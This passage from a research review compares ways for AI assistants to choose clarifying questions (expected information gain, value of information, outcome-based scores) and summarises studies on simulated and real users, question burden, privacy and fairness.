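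*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the benefit of starting broad. A simulated user asks for restaurants in Mumbai but doesn't mention avoiding spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asks about cuisine, then the style of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and uncovers the preference with its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asks about regions of India, dishes from Maharashtra and festivals, and uncovers it only with its fifth.

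Success rates in this benchmark ranged from 32% to 98% and varied widely by topic. With three hidden preferences, the four small models that Tsaknakis and colleagues tested succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. Some successes may be luck, because the assistant could try a new response after each of ten questions and passed as soon as one satisfied every preference. In the most common mistakes, the models learned a preference by asking a good question, then contradicted it or applied it only partly. No method of scoring questions would prevent these mistakes.

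### The whole profile or the next choice?

OPEN and BED-LLM both score a question by what it reveals about the whole profile. Some of that information never affects a prediction. In the example with four personas, the science fan had weights of 2 and −1 and would pick the science article 95.3% of the time. A keener fan with weights of 4 and −2 would pick it 99.8% of the time. Telling these two readers apart could gain up to one bit of information, but the assistant should recommend the science article to both.

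The alternative is to calculate the same gain for a later choice instead of the profile. Statisticians call its average over the choices the assistant will have to predict *expected predictive information gain*. If an answer helps predict those choices only through what it reveals about the profile, this score cannot exceed the information the answer gives about the profile.

The two targets can lead to different questions. Suppose a viewer has a 50% chance of liking subtitled films and, independently, a 20% chance of liking violent ones. Tonight's film is violent and has no subtitles, and viewers follow their taste in violence nine times out of ten.

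| Question | Information about the profile (bits) | Information about tonight's choice (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Do you like subtitled films? | 1 | 0 |
| Do you like violent films? | 0.72 | 0.36 |

An assistant that wants to know the viewer asks about subtitles, while one that wants to predict tonight's choice asks about violence.

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses the predictive score on data from the World Values Survey, with about 130 answers from each of several thousand people in the US and UK. The program asks about some opinions to predict others, so a question about religion can score well if its answer helps predict views on ethics. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score. It asked 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement in prediction that came from using all of a person's available answers. Standard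 adaptive testing kept at most 42%. Adaptive tests usually have a stopping rule too, so the change of target may not explain the whole difference.

A profile score can also help with predictions if it accounts for which preferences go together. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) consider 15 features of an answer that users might care about, such as its level of detail. Simulated users care about only two to four of these on average, and the assistant may ask five questions. The assistant learns from other users' complete profiles that, for example, people who want detail often want worked examples too. It then asks whichever question reveals the most about the pattern behind a user's preferences.

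The final responses matched the users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a questioner trained by trial and error. Most of the benefit came from the learned pattern of how preferences fit together. Choosing each question in light of earlier answers saved only about one question per conversation, so a good model of that pattern may matter more than the rule for picking questions.

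The predictive score seems better when the assistant knows what it will have to predict. But it needs a list of future choices, and it undervalues questions that bear only on choices missing from that list. A profile score is safer for an assistant that will help the same person with tasks nobody has thought of yet. Neither score distinguishes a harmless wrong prediction from a harmful one.

### Real people and simulated ones

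Only one of these studies put questions chosen by information to live participants.

| Study | Who answered | What decided the questions | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues | People, about 40 per version | Information about the profile | The same people's choices of articles |
| Li and colleagues | 388 people, including comparison groups | The model's own judgement | The same people's verdicts on new cases |
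| Xu and colleagues | Survey respondents, from recorded answers | Information about other answers | The respondents' remaining answers |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | GPT-4 | Information about the product | The assigned product |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Simulated film fans | Information about the profile | The simulated fans' ratings |
| Bose and colleagues | Simulated users | Information about the profile | Match with the assigned preferences |
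| Montazeralghaem and colleagues | Simulated film fans | Training on broad-to-narrow questions | Word overlap with the profile |
| Tsaknakis and colleagues | GPT-4o | The model's own judgement | GPT-4o's verdict |

Xu and colleagues come closest to running a second live test. But their respondents had already completed the survey, so the program could not confuse them, tire them or lead them to reconsider an earlier answer.

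The choice of simulator can change results considerably. When Montazeralghaem and colleagues replaced an ordinary Gemini model with a simulator they had trained to find answers in the profile, the same questioners recovered more information. When Tsaknakis and colleagues let the user comment on drafts instead of only answering questions, GPT-4o-mini's success at summarising patents to the user's liking rose from 64% to 100%.

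Simulated people are also more convincing on some subjects than others. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with invented biographies, and it imitated real participants well on articles and email addresses but not on the ethics of stealing bread. Even a realistic simulator starts with a finished profile, so it can't represent someone who discovers a preference halfway through a conversation.

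Real people may not answer a question, so *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) combines the question's expected information gain with the probability of getting a response. If the asker learns nothing from silence, a 1-bit question that 40% of people answer gains 0.4 bits on average, less than a 0.5-bit question that everyone answers.

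## Does choosing questions by decision value beat choosing them by information?

Researchers tried choosing clarifying questions by the worth of their answers well before today's assistants existed. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, worked with StackExchange, a family of websites where people post technical problems. Readers often have to ask for a missing detail, such as the version of an operating system, before they can help. For each new post, the program found similar old posts and took the questions readers had asked about them as candidates. It scored each candidate $q$ by its expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

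$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q) = \sum_a p(a \mid \text{post}, q)\;U(\text{post} + a)$$

The possible answers $a$ also came from the old posts. One neural network estimated how likely each answer was, and another estimated the utility $U$ of the post with that answer added. The formula leaves out the utility of the post as it stands, but this omission doesn't affect the ranking.

Rao and Daumé built the system from about 77,000 posts and compared its rankings with experts' choices on 500 of them. It did better than networks that saw the same material but didn't average over possible answers. However, the network that estimated utility had learned to do so by telling a post's real answer from answers taken from other posts. A high utility therefore meant that an answer resembled what the poster had actually added, and nobody checked whether such answers helped solve the problem.

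### An assistant and its information-seeking twin

REVOIR, the assistant built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, predicts how well the user's task will go. They tested it on ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has several right answers because there are several versions of the film. At each turn, REVOIR works as follows:

1. A language model lists up to five interpretations of the question and rates how well each fits the conversation. The program turns the ratings into weights that add up to one.

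2. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each one, it writes the reply that a user with each interpretation would give.

3. After each simulated reply, the model updates the weights, drafts a final answer, and rates how well that answer would serve each interpretation. The weighted average rating is the value of asking.

4. The model rates the answer it would give now in the same way. It asks the best question only if asking comes out ahead after costs.

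A message carries no penalty up to a word limit. Beyond that, the penalty rises with length and reaches 1, equal to the top rating, at twice the limit.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built REIGN, a version of REVOIR that uses the same prompts and costs but scores a question by how much the reply is expected to concentrate the weights. This score is rescaled expected information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and a rule that asks until entropy falls below a threshold both came close to REVOIR in correctness, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

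Some of the extra questions could come from the units. REVOIR weighs a long message against predicted correctness and the twin weighs it against a share of the uncertainty, so the same cost may deter one more than the other. It is fairer to compare them where they asked about equally often, which the results for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, make possible:

| REVOIR: questions | REVOIR: correctness | Twin: questions | Twin: correctness |
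|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.8 | 0.531 |
| 5.2 | 0.550 | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| 5.6 | 0.553 | 9.1 | 0.536 |

The model scored 0.495 when it answered without asking questions and 0.619 when it was given the right answer to rephrase. REVOIR's lead of about 0.01 at equal numbers of questions is a little under a tenth of that range. The lead is small but probably real, because REVOIR was ahead at all seven word limits. Decision value helped mostly by identifying when more questions would not improve the answer. In the last row, the twin went from two questions to nine and gained only 0.01.

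The prompt also helped the information criterion in this test. It instructs the model to merge any two interpretations that the same answer would satisfy, and the twin uses it too. Merging removes much of the irrelevant uncertainty that an information-seeking assistant can waste questions on, such as whether the user wants Thai or Italian food when both restaurants serve both. The gap would probably be wider if the list kept such distinctions.

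The small model didn't need either score. With a simple prompt to think for a sentence and then ask or answer, it reached 0.541 with 3.8 questions and used about 2,600 tokens per conversation, compared with 10,600 to 21,500 for REVOIR. GPT-5.4-mini benefited more from the scores, because with the simple prompt it hardly asked any questions and gave worse answers. It still asked very few when its reasoning effort was set above "low".

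An assistant can sometimes cover several possible meanings in one answer instead of asking or guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question by listing the actors from the 1947, 1959, 1973 and 1994 versions. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. The grading didn't penalise length, so these scores don't account for the effort of reading a list.

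### Letting the user object

In a second version of the test, a simulated user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong. Acting first can then be better than asking, as in the restaurant example, where the assistant could simply propose a restaurant to the group.

REVOIR approximates the chance of an objection as one minus the largest weight. If the largest weight is 60%, for the 1947 film, the estimated chance of an objection is 40%. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour changed at the smallest and largest word limits.

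| Method and word limit | Questions, no objections allowed | Questions, objections allowed | Corrections | Total exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| REVOIR, largest | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |
| Twin, smallest | 1.96 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 3.63 |
| Twin, largest | 9.06 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 10.21 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when it could rely on corrections, although at the smallest limit there were slightly more corrections than questions saved. The twin barely changed, because its score doesn't include anything that happens after it answers. At their best settings, the twin scored slightly higher on correctness than REVOIR (0.577 against 0.569) but needed 6.9 exchanges instead of 3.6.

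This strategy depends on users noticing mistakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine annotators judge 89 final answers as if they were the user, then compared their verdicts with the simulator's. The verdicts matched on 72 answers. The simulator rejected 18 answers, 10 of which people would have accepted. In six of those 10, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to mean, so a real user might have let the error stand. Corrections also don't help when the first action can't be undone.

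### Making breakfast to someone's taste

The second task was cooking in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B. These are the results for users whose profiles were in neither the training data nor the prompt:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
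|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| Prompted to reason, then ask or act | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, beliefs about whole profiles | 33.0–36.4% | 2.0–2.4 |
| REVOIR, a separate belief for each preference | 49.5–51.0% | 2.0–2.2 |
| The same, with other users' profiles as examples | 55.8–56.0% | 1.9–2.0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

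For users in the training data, the best version of REVOIR reached 58.8% and the fine-tuned model 44.1%. REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned model, with about a fifth of the questions. The 56% for new users is the fairer figure, because for users in the training data, REVOIR's prompt already included the profile its questions were meant to discover, among several others.

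Most of this improvement can't come from how REVOIR chose its questions. When it held beliefs about whole profiles and saw no examples, it did no better than the prompted model, which asked questions about as often. Keeping a separate belief for each preference added about 15 points with the same decision rule and number of questions. The best version also beat the assistant that asked 22 questions, so it must have inferred more from the two answers it received or made better use of them.

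Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not test the otherwise identical information-seeking method in the kitchen experiment. That comparison would have been useful because decision value should have its clearest advantage there, where a user may have many preferences that don't affect the breakfast being made.

### Ten points for a diagnosis, one for an animal

Dong and colleagues used their animal and diagnosis games to test whether an assistant asks more questions when the stakes are higher. There were 100 possible animals and 15 possible diseases, and each question carried the same penalty in both games. Within each game, every correct guess earns the same reward, so a question's value is proportional to its probability gain. Multiplying the reward by ten changes how many questions are worth asking but not which one ranks first.

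Dong and colleagues compared the value rule with a rule that stops at 90% stated confidence in two sample games, one about guessing an animal and one about diagnosing a disease. In the animal game, the value rule ended the questioning after 8 questions and the confidence rule after 17, and both led to the same correct guess. In the diagnosis game, the confidence rule ended it after 9 questions with the wrong disease, while the value rule allowed 13 and led to the right one.

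The overall results with GPT-4.1 are less one-sided. The published totals correspond to ten animal games for every diagnosis:

| Rule | Total utility, question cost 0.01 | Total utility, question cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 |
| Best fixed number of questions | 14.40 | 8.30 |
| Best confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| No questions | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When the penalty for each question was low, asking the maximum number every time worked best. The value rule worked best at the higher penalty, and it didn't require finding the right number of questions or threshold by trial and error.

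With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the size of the advantage is uncertain. At a cost of 0.05, the value rule beats its best rival by 1.36 points in one set of the paper's results and by 0.26 in another. At a cost of 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. An accurate value rule should not do worse on average than acting at once, so the program must have overestimated the value of its questions.

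A calculation for the animal game supports the same conclusion. With 100 equally likely animals, a truthful yes/no answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%. The first question is worth 0.01, less than its cost of 0.05, so an exact version of the rule would guess immediately. GPT-4.1 instead asked 11.5 questions on average and got 74% of the animals right. In the sample game, the program valued an early question at 0.26 when the stated confidence in the best guess was 5%, although a yes/no answer can at most double that chance, a gain of 0.05. The inflated estimates made up for the fact that the rule considers only the next question.

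*CLEAT* tests a similar rule, with worse results. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B predict its chance of success with and without asking a question, and let it ask when the difference passed a threshold. In their version of twenty questions, this lowered its success rate from 49.1% to 39.0%, probably because early questions in this game do little to improve an immediate guess, even though the player can't win without them.

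Dong and colleagues didn't compare their method with one that chose questions by information gain, so their experiments don't show which criterion is better. In the medical game, they also prompted the model to propose questions that would roughly halve the list of diseases, so the candidate questions already reflected an information criterion.

### What a question adds for this particular agent

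Huang and colleagues measure how much a question helps an agent, given the mistakes that agent actually makes. In their example, two agents must predict a coin toss, and both would guess tails if they couldn't ask. One follows the answer and is always right, while the other ignores it and is still right only half the time. The question gives each agent one bit of information, but it raises the first agent's success rate by 50 percentage points and doesn't change the second's.

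In a more realistic case from one of their transcripts, a user planning a trip described the preferred airline as having "the same airline logo on every plane". This reply helped only the trained agent, which used it to pick a suitable itinerary. The untrained agent copied the phrase into a malformed search.

Huang and colleagues call the difference in average score between runs with and without the answer the *residual query value*. The agent may still ask questions in the runs without the answer, so a vital question has a residual value of about zero if the agent would have asked it anyway. The measure is therefore good for deciding when to intervene but poor for grading the question.

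A small network learns to predict the residual value, and the agent learns from the same runs. After training, the network triggers a question whenever it predicts a positive value. Qwen3-4B with this method had the highest average in all ten settings tested. In travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best rival. It still scored 59.5% with the network switched off, so most of the improvement came from the trained agent rather than from the network's choice of questions after training.

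Huang and colleagues also compared decision value with information during training. Every version of the agent learned from task results, and the versions differed only in the score used to select which questions to try. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Setting | No guidance | Guided by information | Guided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56.2 | 61.0 | 63.7 |
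| Turtle puzzles | 26.1 | 28.5 | 29.8 |
| Airline service | 26.7 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| Retail service | 30.5 | 31.7 | 32.5 |
| Telecom service | 22.8 | 20.8 | 24.9 |
| Requests with false premises | 57.3 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

Choosing questions by value came first in every row. Several gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, but the gap for airline service is far larger. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may use up turns the agent needs for the task.

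However, their information score is a poor estimate of expected information gain. The model generates replies to each question without access to the user's intent, and the score is the average change in the log probability of the *true* intent. Suppose two intents are equally likely and a real reply would be right nine times in ten. If the generated replies favor each intent half the time, the probability of the true intent rises to 90% in half the cases and falls to 10% in the rest. The average change is −0.74 bits, although the question's expected information gain is 0.53 bits. A useless question scores zero, so it would rank first if the model's probabilities were consistent. Real models are less consistent, and this guidance did help in four of the six settings. Still, the comparison is weak evidence against properly computed information gain. REVOIR and its twin provide a better test.

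### Doing the task with and without the answer

Residual query value is an outcome score, like the exam benefit in QUEST, the study of textbook questions. Both subtract how well the agent or student could do without the answer.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) use outcomes to decide which clarifying questions a model should learn from. They simulate one user for each reading of an ambiguous question, have each user reply to each candidate clarifying question, and let the model answer. They prefer the question whose resulting answers best match what each user meant. For the Santa question, asking which version the user has in mind would help every user, whereas asking about the spelling of "34th" would help none.

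In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to image generation. They split a detailed description of a photograph into separate facts, hide 1 to 15 of them, and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knows the full description but reveals only what the assistant asks about. The assistant then writes its own description, and its score is the share of hidden facts it recovered.

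Training Qwen3-8B on this score raised the share of hidden details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when it could ask one question per detail. When it could ask no questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, which shows that the gain came from asking better questions rather than from guessing better.

Pranav M R and colleagues present this as a value-of-information problem, but the score is closer to a measure of information. In their example, a user wants a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table matters more than the food, yet the training score gives equal credit for each. They also tried weighting the details by importance. The weighted and unweighted scores correlated at 0.985 or higher, so the weights made almost no difference. But a language model had assigned the weights without knowing why any particular user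 wanted the picture.

Unusually, the study also tested the questions on people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to reproduce a photograph by writing a request and answering questions for as long as they liked. They answered 2.8 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained model, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, although they read and wrote more words. Their answers also raised the image's similarity to the photograph by more, 0.016 instead of 0.009 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The advantage was not significant in rounds with at most one answer, which suggests that it came from the questions. Because the comparison was with the untrained model, this experiment doesn't test decision value against information gain either.

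Outcome scores are also noisy. If an agent succeeds about half the time, it takes 200 runs with the answer and 200 without to measure the difference in success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Huang and colleagues use at most two or three runs of each kind per question, so when the result is simply success or failure, the standard error on a single value can be 40 to 50 points. Their network can average out much of this error across many conversations, but somebody grading a single question would need more runs.

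## Where do the scores disagree with what users value?

Most tests have used simulated users, who answer every question, never tire and know exactly what they want. With real people, a high-scoring question can be a bad one to ask. Sometimes the scoring criterion is sound but the assistant mispredicts how people reply, which better likelihood estimates would fix. Sometimes the score leaves out the burden the question puts on the user. In other cases the criterion rewards the wrong thing, so better estimates won't help.

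### Questions people can't answer

The earlier figure of 0.4 bits for a 1-bit question that 40% of people answer holds only if the ability to answer doesn't depend on the truth. Suppose a crash has two equally likely causes, only the first of which leaves an error message, and the assistant asks what the message says. If 80% of users with the first cause can find the message, 40% of all users can answer, as before. But "I can't find one" makes the second cause five times as likely as the first, so the question's expected information gain is 0.61 bits. The same formula gives this result if the assistant includes "don't know" among the possible answers and estimates how likely that answer is under each hypothesis.

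It is realistic to assume that 40% of questions are answerable. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 remove details from 500 real bug reports. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Only 37% of GPT-5's own questions were answerable by this test. People who report a bug can usually say which version of Python they use, but not in what order the program's internal components run.

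Vijayvargiya and colleagues also estimated which missing details hurt a coding agent most. The agent solved 43.8% of problems from full reports and 23.7% from shortened ones. Missing error messages and similar evidence seemed to hurt most, ahead of missing guidance on how to build the fix, although the margins of error overlap. They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions. Its reward gave equal weight to four criteria: the report doesn't already contain the answer, the question isn't generic, the user can answer it, and it asks about a kind of detail that matters.

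| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Nobody, but the agent saw the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. Nearly all the benefit disappeared without the answerability reward, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%. That seems too little to explain a drop of 12 points, so the questions probably changed in other ways too. The measure of answerability is also rough, because GPT-5 played the user and took its answers from the original report. A real user could run a command and answer with information that wasn't in the report, or might not understand the question.

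People also give wrong answers without realising it. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, asked 53 people to find an assigned product in an online shop. The program asked whether a word such as "rosewood" was relevant to the product, and always chose the word that came closest to splitting the probability in half. People answered correctly 73.1% of the time, were unsure 9.6% and were wrong 17.3%. If every question had those rates, an even split would gain 0.27 bits instead of the 1 bit it would gain if every answer were correct.

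People answered a few questions wrong almost every time, so an assistant would need a separate error rate for each question. It couldn't get those rates by asking users whether a question was easy, since 98% of them said the questions were easy. The program updated its belief with the correct answer whatever people said, so the experiment doesn't show how much their errors would have slowed the search.

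### The harm a poor question does

In that product search, people answered 11.4 questions on average. Most stopped because they had found the product, but 14% stopped because they were tired of answering. Other evidence on effort comes from people using web search engines in the early 2020s. They could ignore a question and scroll down to the results, which someone waiting for an assistant to start work can't do.

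In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people complete search tasks, such as gathering information about Bellevue, Washington. Some saw an ordinary results page, while others also saw a question above the results, with clickable answers. The questions were graded good, middling or poor, and the researchers kept only those on which experts and pilot users agreed. A good one was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five options. A middling one asked whether the user needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska, and a poor one asked what the user would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

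Information gain would rank these questions in the same order. If all five Bellevues are equally likely, the good question gains 2.32 bits and the middling one 0.72. The poor question gains little because it presupposes that the user means the hospital.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Relevant results found per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.7 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 1.9 |
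| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 1.7 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 2.0 |
| One with every search, of any grade | 3.17–3.32 | 1.2–1.4 |

People who saw only poor questions were less satisfied than people who saw none. Expected information gain can't reflect this, because it is never negative and so never scores asking a question below not asking. It leaves out the downside of asking, which doesn't seem to be only lost time, because the people who saw only poor questions found relevant results slightly faster than those who saw none. The differences in satisfaction are small compared with the spread of individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of about 1.2 in most groups.

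The earlier *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) also found that good questions help and poor ones do harm. It counted middling questions as harmful too, but in the later study they did about as well as good ones.

The burden a question places on the user also depends on what came before it. In the later study, average satisfaction was 3.33 when a good question followed another good one and 3.04 when it followed a poor one. An assistant that subtracts a fixed amount for each question would not account for this difference. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) reviews experiments in which the burden of interruptions depended on when they came, what the robot asked and how many there were.

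Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, analysed which questions people had labelled as useful in two collections of Bing searches. In one, people rated 64.6% of questions with two possible answers as good, and 84.8% of those with five. In the other, questions with three answers did best and those with two did worst. This fits the information criterion, since more options can carry more bits. But the first collection contains only 22 different questions, so some other difference between them may explain the ratings. Rahmani and colleagues also found higher ratings for questions with a positive tone, which information gain doesn't measure.

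### "Does it have more than six letters?"

Suppose a user is thinking of a dolphin, a penguin, an eagle, a bat, an octopus, a tortoise, a cobra or a salmon. "Is it warm-blooded?" splits the eight animals evenly. So does "Does its name have more than six letters?" Each question provides 1 bit of information, and together they provide 2.

The spelling question scores as well as the other question because expected information gain depends only on how the answers divide the hypotheses. Value of information depends on that division and on the utilities of the actions, but on nothing else about the question.

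Adding a noise model can widen the gap between the scores and what users value. Nearly everyone can count letters, but some people aren't sure whether a penguin is warm-blooded. If users get the biology wrong one time in ten, the warm-blooded question scores 0.53 bits, while the spelling question still scores 1. The spelling question would score lower only if users disagreed about the name, for example by calling the tortoise a turtle.

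Questions about the length of a name score well mostly when the hypotheses are a list of named things, such as animals, products or files. If the unknown is a person's taste in films, asking about the length of a film's title would score badly, because the answer gives almost no information about that taste. Choosing the right hypotheses therefore removes many of the silliest questions.

*CLAIM* scores a question by its simulated reply, so it would rate a plain question and a long-winded version equally if they drew the same reply. In the study by Siro and colleagues, the wordy GPT-4 questions were more than twice as long as the human-written ones, which averaged 9.7 words and needed only a fifth-grade reading level. The extra words take effort to read, and the score could include a penalty for that effort. Tact is harder to score, because the same wording may bother one user and not another.

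### Questions that reveal too much

An assistant booking a sushi dinner might need to know whether anyone in the group avoids raw fish. Suppose one group in ten includes someone who does, and the reason is equally likely to be pregnancy, illness or dislike. Asking whether anyone avoids it gains 0.47 bits. Also asking for the reason raises the gain to 0.63 bits, although the booking would be the same whatever the reason.

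Information gain wrongly counts learning private facts as a benefit. Value of information gives the two questions equal scores because knowing the reason doesn't change the decision. This removes the reward for prying, but the assistant would need a separate penalty for disclosure to prefer the more discreet question.

People seem to mind when chatbots ask for personal information. In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots designed to extract personal data often made participants uncomfortable with their questions, especially irrelevant ones. One participant had been talking about relationships with siblings when the chatbot suddenly asked for their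 contact information. These experiments don't show how people feel about an ordinary assistant that needs one personal detail.

A "don't know" or "prefer not to say" option doesn't fully solve this. If pregnant people decline to answer more often than others, the assistant can infer from a refusal that the user is more likely to be pregnant. A correct calculation of information gain would count that inference in the question's favour, even though the user was trying to prevent it.

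### When users haven't decided what they want

In *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, Tix and Binsted ran a pilot in which eight people asked GPT-3.5 for 14 short documents, such as emails. GPT-3.5 asked each person three questions and then wrote two versions, one with the answers and one without. About half the users preferred the version written without the answers.

The questions may still have been useful. Participants liked the ones that gave them new ideas, but the documents often copied their answers and added little, which is a fault in the writing. Participants saw no benefit in giving their name or organisation, because they could fill in those details later. If the user might belong to any of 1,000 equally likely organisations, asking which one gains almost 10 bits, but filling in a blank later takes only a few seconds. Value of information would correctly give that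 question a low score.

In a larger study, Tix (2024, *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*) prompted three models to ask more thought-provoking questions and keep more ideas of their own. Across 71 pairs of documents, users preferred the one written with answers to the questions in 41 cases and the one written without them in 25, with no preference in five. Tix reports a p-value of 0.028, but a two-sided test without the ties gives about 0.065, so the evidence is weaker than the reported value suggests. In the 36 cases where users revised a document, the final preferences were 18 to 13.

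Seventy-four percent of users said the questions made them think about their request in new ways. One said that answering them would be "valuable, even if I were still writing the letter myself". Expected information gain doesn't count what users learn from the questions, because it measures only what the assistant learns.

One participant wanted to write to a friend they had fought with 20 years earlier. Suppose the assistant asks whether they want to apologise or only to get back in touch, and they have never thought about it. If their answer depends on how the assistant phrases the question, the question has zero information gain about any existing preference, but the participant still comes away with a clearer idea of what to write.

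A designer could redefine the unknown as what the user would want after thinking it over. The assistant would then need a model of how people make up their minds, and someone would have to decide which changes of mind count as help. "Would you like to apologise, as most people would?" may settle the matter as quickly as a question that helps the user think, but by pushing them towards an answer. A noise model can't distinguish the two cases, because both end with a confident reply.

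### Satisfied users check less

User satisfaction is also a flawed measure of how good a question is. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions with three stated requirements each, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement. For example, a user who wanted to install the lock themselves might get a model that suited that preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

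People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't. They also accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. At those rates, asking questions would have to prevent a quarter of the faulty recommendations to keep the number accepted unchanged from rising.

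People also missed faults more often when the fault was close to something the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of those recommendations compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. Some of the extra acceptance may have been reasonable, because the recommendations followed the preferences people had just given. The experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting a recommendation that fits better.

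The error here is in the model of the user, who may check an assistant's work less carefully after answering its questions. This matters for assistants that rely on people to correct them, like the one built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues.

### Users with unusual preferences

Value of information averages over users, and an average can favour saving the majority some effort over getting things right for a minority. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study this with a mathematical model. In their model, a user has $n$ preferences, the assistant asks about $k$ of them and guesses the rest, and $B$ guesses are wrong. The user's utility is

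$$U = n - k - B$$

so answering a question costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose an email has six style features. Ninety percent of users want the formal option for all six, and the other 10% want the direct option for all six. One question is enough to tell the groups apart.

| | Formal users | Direct users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing and write formally | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Ask one question | 5 | 5 | 5 |

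In this example, nine users in ten are better off if the assistant writes their email without asking a question, but the tenth gets an email that is wrong in every respect. An assistant that maximises the average benefit to users never asks. Information gain favours asking, because the answer removes all the uncertainty. The average is calculated correctly, so the disagreement is about whether a small saving for many people can outweigh a large loss for a few.

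Park and colleagues add a parameter, $\gamma$, for how much inequality matters:

$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\text{users}} U^{\,1-\gamma}\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0$, this ranks choices by the average. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it compares average square roots, which are 2.20 without the question and 2.24 with it, so the assistant asks.

They also tried this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The program had to work out which two each person liked best. It chose its questions by information gain and counted each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess. The best number of questions was 4 with $\gamma = 0$, 9 with $\gamma = 5$ and all 10 with $\gamma = 10$. But in the theoretical model, where a question counts as much as a mistake, the best number can rise at first and then fall back to zero as concern for equality grows.

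Park and colleagues assume that answering takes everyone the same effort. Answering is probably harder for people who type slowly or are using a second language, so extra questions could help one minority while burdening another.

### Does adding a cost repair the score?

A defender of information scores could reply that adding the missing inputs would fix all these problems. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested this for effort in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. In one of their methods, an assistant asks a question only when the question's estimated information gain about the user's needs exceeds a threshold for the effort of asking. They compared this method with simpler rules, using eight models and simulated customers.

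Each question adds one unit to the burden score, plus up to one more for being hard to read and up to one more for not being worth asking. An LLM judge sets both additions. The results are averages on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rule for asking | Task success | Burden on the user | Judged value of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
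| Information gain against a cost | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
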